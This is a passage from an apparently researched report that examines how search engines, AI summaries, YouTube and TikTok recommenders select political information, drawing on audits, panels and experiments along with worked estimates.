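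A log of recommendations would make this app's readers seem to read more widely than they do, and a log of clicks would miss most of what the app offered them.

### A rough estimate for one person

No study has measured how much of a person's political information is algorithmically selected across television and phone together. The figures above allow a rough estimate. Suppose that Mara, the user who scrolled through 100 posts, is 22 and watches three minutes of national television news a day, the average for her age group. That is 21 minutes a week. The selected share of her political information is then:

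(phone minutes × fraction selected) ÷ (phone minutes + television minutes)

In the low case, she sees 21 seconds of political content a day on her phone, or about 2.5 minutes a week, and algorithms select the 47% that comes through social media, music and video apps. In the high case, she sees five minutes a day, or 35 a week, and algorithms select 81%, which also includes content from browsers and all other apps except those for news, messaging and search. This gives a range of **5% to 50%**.

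The answer depends heavily on television:

| Person | National TV news per week | Selected share, low case | Selected share, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches no television news | 0 minutes | 47% | 81% |
| Average viewer aged 18–24 | 21 minutes | 5% | 50% |
| Average viewer aged 55 or over | 350 minutes | 0.3% | 7% |

Several assumptions lie behind these numbers:

- Everything political in social media, music and video apps counts as algorithmically selected, including videos that people searched for. This makes the estimate too high.
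- Search results count as not selected, although software ranks them. This makes it too low.
- All national television news counts as political, although some of it is about storms and celebrities. This also makes it too low.
- The mix of apps is the same for everyone, and figures from different years between 2023 and 2024, along with the older screenshot study, can be combined.
- Radio, print, local television news, computers and conversation are left out.

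News watched through YouTube on a television set is also missing, and it could matter. YouTube accounted for 13.8% of American television time in May 2026, compared with 20.4% for all of cable, according to PPC Land's *YouTube gains 0.4 points to 13.8% of US TV* (2026). Cable news accounted for about 5% of television time in October 2025, based on the Nielsen figures in Sports Video Group's *Nielsen’s The Gauge* (2025). If even a tenth of YouTube viewing on television sets is about politics, that is more than a quarter of the time spent watching cable news.

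The first row of the table may be more realistic for an individual than the second, because an average of three minutes a day probably combines many young people who watch no television news with a few who watch a lot. If Mara watches none, algorithms select between about half and four fifths of her political information.

Algorithms select the same amount in all three rows, between one and 28 minutes a week, because television changes only the total. Many people who get most of their political information through algorithms get very little that way, and they may get little from other sources too.

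## Google Search: from ranked links to written answers

The estimates for Mara counted search results as not selected, but Google ranks the results for each query and the user decides which to open. Since 2024, Google has also answered many queries with a summary written by a language model, which leaves the user less to decide.

### What Google shows and what people open

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, measured what Google showed people separately from what they chose to visit. They recruited American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections. A browser extension saved the Google results shown to the volunteers, while other records showed which results they opened and which sites they visited, whether or not they came from Google. The version published in *Nature* in 2023 covers 102,114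 pages of results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*.

The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats. The 2022 version gives these gaps:

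| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people opened | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Supporters of the two parties saw similar results on Google, opened less similar ones, and differed most in their browsing as a whole. In 2020, the gap between the results they saw was about the size of the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap between the sites they visited was comparable to the one between Fox News and Breitbart. Unreliable news was also rarer in what Google showed than in what people opened. That year, 0.72% of results pages included a link to an unreliable site, while 2.03% of the results people opened were from one.

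The wording of people's queries, along with traits such as age, largely explained the small gap in results. Google showed little sign of tailoring news to users' politics. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than by other routes. Search probably makes most people's news slightly less partisan than it would be if they only visited sites they already knew.

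The method scores sites rather than articles, so a fair report and a slanted column from the same newspaper get the same score. It also compares people with one another, so if Google slanted its results in the same direction for everyone, the gap between Republicans and Democrats would still be close to zero.

### Experiments with slanted rankings

Ronald Robertson had already studied that second danger with the psychologist Robert Epstein. Their 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to a US Senate committee, describes five experiments with 4,556 people. Participants read short biographies of election candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and chose again. In each of the first four experiments, everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Some people saw the pages most favourable to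 one candidate first, others saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a balanced ranking.

The fourth experiment asked 2,100 Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election:

| Ranking favoured | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Gillard | 45% | 70% |
| Abbott | 45% | 33% |
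| Neither | 48% | 54% |

Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect and put its size at 37%, the increase in support for whichever candidate the ranking favoured, from 701 people to 961 in the two slanted groups combined. The figure is easily misread as the share of people who changed their minds, which was 19% on net (260 of 1,400). Zweig argued in *Watching the watchers* that the measure exaggerates the effect because it adds up manipulations in opposite directions, when a real manipulator would choose one. The 37% does overstate the share of people who switched, but each switch in a two-candidate race changes the margin by two votes, so 37 points is a fair estimate of the change in the margin among these participants.

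The more serious objection is that the participants knew almost nothing else about the candidates. They rated their familiarity with the two Australians at 1.9 out of 10, so the mock search engine supplied nearly all their information. In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung argued that people who are asked for an opinion, told to do some research and then asked again may reasonably assume they should update their answer. The rankings were also far more slanted than real ones, and participants had to reach the fourth or fifth page to find anything strongly favouring the other candidate. Gelman and Fung were nevertheless impressed that all 60 comparisons in the paper went in the predicted direction.

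The fifth experiment partly tests the objection. It took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted and who rated their familiarity with the three main candidates at about 8 out of 10. The favoured candidate gained 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the candidate. This experiment differed in other ways too, but the effect was much smaller, as one would expect if people with other sources of information are harder to persuade.

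Two larger numbers from the paper have circulated widely. For India, the claim that slanted rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters depends on leaving out the 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. With them included, the paper's measure gives 10.6%. The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American sample, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Zweig pointed out that anyone who checks enough small groups will find a large effect by chance.

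Later experiments have reproduced the effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election and found a 39% increase on the same measure. A banner warning that the ranking was biased reduced the increase to 22%, and labels on each result reduced it to 14%. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found increases of 18% to 31% on three topics outside elections, including fracking, among Americans who said they had no strong views. Epstein co-wrote both papers and their designs were similar, so they confirm the effect in this setting but don't show how large it is elsewhere. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), a separate experiment, suggests one reason for caution, because 19% of its 257 participants, who already held opinions on the topic they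 searched, abandoned the search.

The Indian result allows a rough estimate of what a slanted search engine could do in an election. Suppose, as Epstein and Robertson did in one example, that 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided. If slanted rankings switched 3.6% of these undecided voters, the average gain in India, they would switch 0.29% of the electorate:

0.80 × 0.10 × 0.036 = 0.0029

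In a two-candidate race, that would change the margin by about 0.6 percentage points. Epstein and Robertson reached 2 points by assuming a larger effect. Even 0.6 points would have been enough to reverse the Australian election, which they say was decided by 0.24%. But the calculation assumes that every undecided voter searches for the candidates and gets a ranking as lopsided as the experimental one. It also assumes that the change lasts until election day, though Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that it might fade within hours. They thought weeks of repeated exposure would strengthen it instead, but no experiment here tested that.

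*Search Engine Agendas*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Google has denied ever re-ranking results to manipulate users, and that Epstein conceded he had no evidence of any search company trying to sway an election this way.

### When the software writes the answer

An AI summary is an answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows with its results. Google calls its version AI Overviews. Few people ask chatbots for news, but Google users get these summaries without asking.

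Even a slanted ranking keeps the other side's pages on the list, further down. In a summary, the software chooses which individual claims to include and how to word them. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, the median summary was 67 words long. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but users clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Readers can still scroll down to the ordinary links, but if they don't, they can't tell what the summary left out.

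An earlier experiment suggests that answer boxes may lead people to read less without making them harder to persuade. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, participants who saw an answer box above slanted search results clicked on 21% fewer of them than participants without the box. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 49% with the box and 44% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

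The best evidence on how summaries affect real searches comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, in January 2026. Each participant installed an extension for the Chrome browser on a desktop computer, which recorded their searches for two weeks. Chance decided which of three versions of Google they used:

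- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension deleted every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool, whenever they searched.

Google produced a summary for about 42% of queries. For those queries, people who saw the summary clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose browser extension had removed it. Summaries therefore cut clicks by 38%. Of these searches, 72% led to no outside website with summaries, compared with 54% without them.

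Queries that produced no summary serve as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. As expected, the two groups behaved similarly there, with 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search. Removing the summaries also didn't change how often people searched. Across all queries, including those that produced no summary, the group using Google as usual made 0.52 clicks per search, nearly a fifth fewer than the 0.64 made by the group without summaries.

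A summary's position on the page matters, as a result's position did in the experiments on ranking. More than 80% of summaries appeared at the top of the page, and nearly all the lost clicks came from those searches. The result directly below a top summary lost about half its clicks. Summaries lower down had no measurable effect, but Google may place them there for different kinds of queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

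At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen concluded that summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. The ratings are good evidence that people did not miss the summaries, but weaker evidence that the summaries were useless. The ratings covered all of a person's searches, most of which the extension did not change, and saving a few seconds on a query may not change a person's overall impression.

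More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to Google or were unsure. This may be the more important result for persuasion, because it means a company could change what appears at the top of a search page without most users realising.

In Robertson and colleagues' study, partisanship came mainly from what people chose to click. If people click less and read the same summary whatever their politics, what they learn from search may become less partisan. But more people would then take in any mistake or slant in the summary without checking it.

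### The AI Mode group

AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation in which Google's Gemini model answers users' questions and follow-ups. Participants in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, fewer than people who saw ordinary results with summaries. The true difference may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted an entire conversation as one search.

Many people dropped out of the group, however. Some removed the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain web results, which Agarwal and Sen also counted as dropping out. Attrition of this kind undoes much of the benefit of random assignment, so Agarwal and Sen treated the results for this group as exploratory. The people who remained presumably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, yet they still rated their experience of search at about 3 out of 5, a point below the other groups.

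The participants also had to use AI Mode, even for queries that needed only a link to a familiar website. People who choose it for a complicated question may well like it more. As with news sources, AI Mode can reach many people without being used heavily. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* reported Google's statement that more than a billion people now use AI Mode each month, but also gave an estimate that only 0.34% of American searches moved into it between January and April 2026.

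### Why estimates of AI summaries range from 18% to 42%

Pew Research Center found summaries on 18% of searches. According to Search Engine Land, the research firm SparkToro found them on "more than 20%". Both figures are about half, or less than half, of Agarwal and Sen's 42%.

| Searches with a summary | Period | Whose searches | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | March 2025 | 900 US adults in a survey panel | Any device with the panel's tracking app |
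| Over 20% | January–April 2026 | US panel of the web-traffic company Similarweb | Desktop and mobile browsers, without Google's own app |
| 42% | January–February 2026 | US Prolific participants who used Google regularly | Desktop Chrome only |

Pew's figure may be lower than Agarwal and Sen's because Google could have expanded the feature in the ten months between the two studies. Pew's method may also have contributed, since its researchers reran the searches in April and recorded whether a summary appeared then, without seeing the original pages.

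The date can't explain the gap between SparkToro and Agarwal and Sen, whose studies overlapped. SparkToro assumed that two thirds of searches take place on phones. If summaries appeared on 42% of desktop searches in its data too, an overall figure of 20% would require a rate of 9% on phones:

(⅓ × 42%) + (⅔ × 9%) = 20%

A difference this large between devices is possible but seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The kinds of searches people make probably matter too. In Pew's data, summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. Suppose one group makes 70% short searches and 30% long ones, and another does the opposite. At Pew's rates, the first group would see summaries on about 22% of searches and the second on about 40%, even though Google treats both groups the same. Participants in paid online studies, searching at a desk, may well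 type more long questions than the public does. Agarwal and Sen gave a similar explanation for why another study found summaries on 67% of its curated queries.

For the American public in early 2026, a figure in the twenties is probably closer to the truth, while 42% is a better guide for regular desktop users. The share of people who see any summaries at all is a separate measure. In Pew's study, 58% of people saw at least one in a single month.

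Estimates of lost clicks also vary. Pew found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one, a drop of almost half. SparkToro put the drop at nearly 60%. Neither study assigned summaries at random, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of questions that trigger them. Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that this bias is small. Among their participants who used ordinary Google, people clicked 40% less on queries with summaries than on other queries, which is very close to the 38% drop in their experiment. The higher estimates may therefore come mostly from differences in users, devices and definitions of a click. The 38% figure is the best-supported estimate of the causal effect, at least for desktop users like theirs.

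### From lost clicks to changed beliefs

Agarwal and Sen, Pew and SparkToro measured what people did, but not what they came to believe about the subjects they searched for. A person who stops at the summary may accept it, doubt it or forget it. Agarwal and Sen also asked how much people trusted AI-generated information, and found the same level of trust in all three groups at the end.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested beliefs directly, though only with mock search pages. They showed 2,004 people results on one of four debated health issues, with a summary that emphasized benefits, a summary that emphasized harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they emphasized by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.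 Summaries that emphasized harms also shifted people's intentions and support for policies by about 0.2 standard deviations, while those that emphasized benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary that emphasized harms changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, where people were less likely to read it first.

These effects are large for a few sentences of text, but the researchers designed the experiment so that each summary took a side. These studies don't show how often Google's real summaries do so on disputed questions, and a balanced summary could have almost no effect. People who search because they want to know the answer might also be easier to persuade than paid participants, or they might check more carefully.

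The studies of real searches also don't show how many summaries concern public affairs. The average person in Agarwal and Sen's group with ordinary Google made 98 searches in two weeks, which implies about 41 summaries. In Pew's data, news websites made up 5% of the sources that summaries cited. If 5% of summaries were about the news, that person would have seen about two in those two weeks. Summaries on health or money, where people may have fewer fixed opinions, would add chances to persuade them.

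## YouTube and TikTok: separating the recommender from the viewer

People who use a search engine choose the subject, but on YouTube and TikTok they can watch whatever comes next. The ranked share is high on both: TikTok's users spend more than 70% of their time in For You, and YouTube once said that recommendations drove a similar share of its viewing. Neither figure shows that the recommender changes what people watch. Suppose Mara watches ten videos about bicycle repair, all by clicking on recommendations. Without recommendations, she would have gone to the same few channels and watched nine of the ten anyway. Her ranked share is 100%, but the counterfactual difference is only 10%. A recommender that only guessed what people were about to look for would have a very high ranked share, but its only effect would be to save them from having to search.

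Most research on this problem concerns political extremism. In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube led viewers from videos of Trump rallies to white supremacist rants, and from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. She thought it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Most early studies measured either what YouTube recommends or what people watch, and their results seemed to conflict.

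### Bots that watch nothing but politics

The largest audit is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 100,000 automated accounts, known as sock puppets. Each account played 100 political videos for 30 seconds each, all from the same position on a five-step scale from very left to very right. The researchers recorded the account's homepage, then had it start from one video and follow the top sidebar recommendation ("up next") for 20 steps.

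The homepage recommendations tended to match the accounts' training. The first video was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the first eight videos, only 34% of those shown to very-left accounts were very left, and 48% of those shown to very-right accounts were very right. Some of the other videos came from the opposite side.

There was little sign of escalation along the trail. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the left-wing videos that very-left accounts watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of the right-wing videos that very-right accounts watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79. But the share of recommendations from channels on lists of extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise "problematic" sources doubled, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts received at least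 one such recommendation. That 36% is roughly what a small chance at each step adds up to. If each of 20 steps carries a 2% chance, the chance of at least one such recommendation is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The lists are also broad and include socialists and religious conservatives as well as white nationalists.

Audits can also disagree with each other. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, since even accounts trained on a balanced mix received mostly right-leaning homepages. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit that used 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion.

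### People who mostly watch something else

Browsing panels gave less cause for alarm. A CSSLab study of YouTube by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used Nielsen's records of 309,813 Americans' desktop browsing from 2016 to 2019. If recommendations pulled people towards the far right, far-right videos should be more common late in a viewing session and in longer sessions. The researchers found neither pattern. They also found that 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, which left little opportunity for recommendations to move viewers gradually towards the far right.

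They also looked at the page each person had open just before a far-right video. It was a page outside YouTube in 41% of cases, another YouTube video in 36%, and the YouTube homepage, which is also ranked, in 8%. Recommendations might therefore have led to about 44% of far-right views, if everyone who went from one video to another was following a recommendation. This upper limit could be somewhat higher, because the method missed videos playing in background tabs. People who mainly watched far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites, which suggests they liked this material wherever they found it.

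The Nielsen data contain only what people opened. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) filled part of this gap in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, using a browser extension that also saved the recommendations beside each video. They followed 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Their "extremist" channels include those of white supremacists. Their "alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The most prominent of these is Joe Rogan's, which not everyone would classify that way.

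Only 15% of participants watched any alternative channel, and 6% watched any extremist one. A group of 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 93% of the views came from people who already subscribed to at least one alternative channel.

The study also gave the "rabbit hole" a definition strict enough to count. Each row of this table adds a condition to the ones above it:

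| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is very few, but the last two conditions may make the figure too low. If a viewer discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2018 and then subscribed, their visits to it in 2020 would not count as rabbit holes. The researchers call their figure a lower bound and point out that the most susceptible people may have been radicalised earlier.

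### Why the audits and the panels disagreed

The two kinds of study agree more than their conclusions suggest. When participants in the 2020 panel were watching a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to another alternative channel. The sock-puppet studies similarly found that YouTube recommends partisan videos to accounts that are watching partisan videos.

The difference is how often anyone is in that position. A sock puppet watches 100 political videos in a row and then accepts every recommendation. In the panel, 97% of views were of mainstream news or of channels with no political label, and recommendations for alternative or extremist channels were very rare on those videos. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only what users would see if they followed the recommendations.

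YouTube also changed its system in 2019, and said the changes halved the viewing of "borderline" videos that came from recommendations. This could explain why later studies found few rabbit holes. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because CSSLab's data come mostly from before the change and also show no drift within sessions.

Neither bot audits nor user panels measure how much recommendations change what a person watches. Suppose a bot follows every recommendation, and 30% of what it watches is far-right. That would be alarming if the person it imitates would otherwise have watched no far-right videos, and reassuring if 60% of that person's viewing would otherwise have been far-right. The audit can't distinguish these cases because a bot has no habits of its own to compare with. A panel records people's habits but doesn't show what they would have watched if they had followed only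 the recommendations.

### Bots that copy real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They began with another Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded on desktop computers from October 2021 to December 2022. From those who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew histories of 120 consecutive videos and selected 125 of them, each belonging to what they call a focal user. Thirty-two were centrist and 93 leaned far right to varying degrees. Only about 1% of the histories they classified showed heavy far-right viewing, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two of these.

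The experiment then ran as follows for each focal user:

1. Four bots with fresh Google accounts watched the first 60 videos of the history in the same order. At this point YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the focal user's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
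4. The researchers scored the partisanship of every video by its channel and compared the paths.

They repeated this two or three times for most focal users, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts. Altogether the bots followed 1,304 paths.

The measure of interest is a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the user's experience − partisanship of the algorithmic path

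Higher scores are further to the right. If a user's actual videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08, meaning that the person's choices were further right than the recommendations the bot followed. For a right-wing viewer, a negative preference would mean that following the recommendations led further right than the person's own choices did.

The researchers then modelled how the gap varied:

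preference at step *t* = α + β₁*t* + β₂C + β₃R + β₄F

Here C, R and F are the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60. The estimates of α were positive for all three rules. Partisan scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so they can also be put in SDs:

| Rule the bot followed | α | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.20 |
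| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues take these values as evidence that recommendations moderate what people watch. But α is easily misread as the average gap. As the equation is written, it is the gap at the start for someone who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first 60, which describes hardly anyone here. For a more realistic viewer with 40 centrist and 20 far-right videos, the "up next" estimate is:

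0.029 − (40 × 0.001) + (20 × 0.003) = 0.049

That is roughly 0.6 SD, since the published coefficients are too heavily rounded to give a precise figure. The direct comparison of paths is easier to trust. Centrist users and their bots differed little, and the gap widened as users' viewing became more extreme. For the heaviest far-right viewers, following the recommendations led to much more moderate videos than the ones they watched. The coefficient for *t* was practically zero, so the gap stayed about the same over the 60 videos.

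A second experiment measured how long past viewing continues to affect recommendations. Bots copied the viewing histories of 44 of the far-right users for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history. Its recommendations also became roughly neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right ones remained after 90. Someone who loses interest in extreme videos can therefore clear them from their recommendations fairly quickly, as long as they watch something else.

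### What the bots can't establish

The most important limitation is that the measured "preference" doesn't show what a person would have watched with no recommender at all. The control bot copies what a real person watched on YouTube, where recommendations were already available.

Suppose the sidebar lists 20 videos, two of them far-right, and a viewer always picks one of those two. A bot that picks at random gets a far-right video 10% of the time and the viewer gets one 100% of the time, so the study would find a strong moderating effect. But if the viewer would have found such videos only half the time by searching, the sidebar has doubled their far-right viewing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube doesn't lead passive viewers to extreme videos, but weaker evidence about people who are looking for extreme material and use recommendations to find more.

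The viewing data also cover only desktop computers, while much of YouTube's audience is on phones. The data date from 2021 and 2022, and the bots ran in early 2023. The results therefore may not apply to later versions of YouTube or to the one Tufekci was writing about, which predated the 2019 changes. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The main analysis left out the roughly one-fifth of videos that had no partisan score.

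The study's main outcome was partisanship. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the analysis with a score for how "anti-establishment" a channel is, but no consistent effect with a score for popularity. The study did not measure the accuracy of the content. A recommender could lead people away from partisan channels and towards bad medical advice, and these scores would show only the move away from partisan channels.

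### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Tufekci's argument also implies that recommendations change people's opinions, which only experiments on people can test. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans, the first about gun control and the other three about the minimum wage.

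In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue and returned a week later to watch videos. The researchers assigned liberals and conservatives a first video from their own side and randomly assigned moderates one from either side. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. They were also randomly assigned to balanced or slanted recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed it. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered the questions again.

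The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose a mix of videos 6 percentage points more liberal than liberals who received balanced ones, and conservatives chose a mix 12 points less liberal. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points. This is smaller than the 25-point gap between the slanted recommendations (three in four from one side) and the balanced ones (two in four) because the slant followed the last video watched, so a single click on an opposing video reversed it. A person clicking at random would have a 75% chance of watching their own side on the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% on the next three, which averages 62%, or 12 points above one half.

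Opinions barely moved. The researchers measured them on an index from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. On an index of five-point questions, 0.04 is the shift that would result if 16% of people moved one step on every question. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. There were two exceptions, both in the third experiment:

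- Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative on the minimum wage than those who got balanced ones.
- Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative if their recommendations were slanted.

These exceptions weaken any claim that the effect is zero, because both are in the direction of the slant and come from the largest of the first three experiments, with 2,715 people in the analysis. But similar conditions in the other experiments had no clear effect, and even 0.05 is a small effect for an algorithm more one-sided than YouTube's at the time. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, the choice of the first video also shifted opinions slightly, which suggests that the experiments could detect persuasion.

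The fourth experiment tested the effect of a rabbit hole. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on one side of the minimum wage debate, with no choice of what came next. The videos became steadily more extreme for some participants and stayed at the same level for others. The escalation made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues had to create the escalation artificially, because the real YouTube recommendations they collected did not become more extreme. The recommendations that followed extreme videos were, if anything, slightly more moderate.

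Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. Many people have also heard the arguments on these two issues before. A slanted feed might have a larger effect on a new subject, over a longer time, or on a group of susceptible people too small to detect in a sample of this size. The researchers acknowledge these limits. Even so, the experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that recommended videos determine an ordinary viewer's politics.

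### How much of a TikTok feed is personal

TikTok's For You feed gives users less to choose from, since it plays one video at a time and they can only watch or swipe. The time people spend in the feed doesn't show how much the software tailors videos to each person. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimated the extent of this tailoring using data donated by 347 users. It analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 donors whose histories contained at least that many.

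Recommender systems have to balance *exploiting* a user's known interests, by offering more of what the user seems to like, with *exploring*, by trying something new to see how the user responds. TikTok doesn't label which videos serve which aim, so the researchers compared each video with the user's earlier activity. They counted a video as exploiting a known interest if, for instance, it shared a hashtag with one the user had liked among the previous 50, or came from the same creator as one they had watched to the end.

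By this test, a little over half of the videos exploited known interests. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since popular hashtags appear on so many videos. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled videos between users' histories, which removes any personalisation, and about 20% still matched. Subtracting those 20 points from roughly 50% gives the lower end of their published range, 30% to 50%.

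A slightly different calculation gives a single figure. If *x* is the share that is really personalised, and 20% of the remainder match by chance, then:

*x* + 0.2 × (1 − *x*) = 0.5

The estimated share of personalised videos is about 38%. This assumes that the test detects every personalised video, which is doubtful because TikTok can also recommend a video because similar users enjoyed it, without any shared hashtag or creator, so the true share may well be higher.

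TikTok's software also chose the remaining videos, but those choices couldn't be linked to the user's past in this test. The 30% to 50% figure doesn't measure how much personalization changed what these people watched, because nobody knows what they would have watched on a TikTok that didn't learn from them.

### Watching, liking or following

If platforms learn mainly from likes and follows, users have some deliberate control over their feeds. If they learn mainly from how long people watch, a moment's hesitation over an upsetting video may bring more of the same. The studies give conflicting answers about TikTok:

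| Study | Whose behaviour | What affected the feed most |
|---|---|---|
| Boeker and Urman's audit, about 2021 | Bots | Following |
| Vombatkere and colleagues | Real users | Following and liking, with watching a weaker influence |
| Mosnar and colleagues, early 2025 | Bots | Watching for longer |
| Yan and Wu, April 2025 | Bots | Searching first, because watching alone was not enough |

In the data donations, the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. They also got 30% of their videos from creators they followed, compared with 2%. The comparison is partly circular, because the test counts a video as personalised when it resembles something the user liked or followed. People who like and follow more will therefore tend to score higher even if TikTok ignores what they do.

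In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat the earlier audits with new bots in January and February 2025. The attempt took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was missing essential parts, and the link to another team's code did not work. TikTok had changed its pages and added many more livestreams and advertisements, and it banned 20 of the new bots during or after the work.

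The results had changed too. In the original audit, two bots that behaved identically had feeds with an average similarity of 35%. In 2025, measured by hashtags, the figure was 10%. Watching had also replaced following as the strongest influence on the feed. When the researchers later requested the bots' records from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The bots used TikTok's website, where real users' likes and follows also went unrecorded. Watching may therefore have appeared to matter most because it was the only signal that reached the system, rather than because TikTok had rewritten its algorithm.

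The effect of location also looked large or modest depending on how similarity was measured. Feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States when the measure was the proportion of hashtags they shared. When the measure was whether two videos had any hashtag in common, similarity was around 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

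In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) found that having bots watch partisan videos did not make their feeds noticeably partisan. The bots first had to search for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC. After training, left- and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same top comments under neutral election videos, but the order differed considerably on a quarter of the videos.

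This conflicts with *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), in which bots did develop partisan feeds after watching up to 400 videos from one side. Across 323 runs, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Because the bots followed the same script, differences in how Republicans and Democrats use the app can't explain the gap directly. The gap might come from the supply of videos or from TikTok's ranking rules, but the researchers could not determine which. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations.

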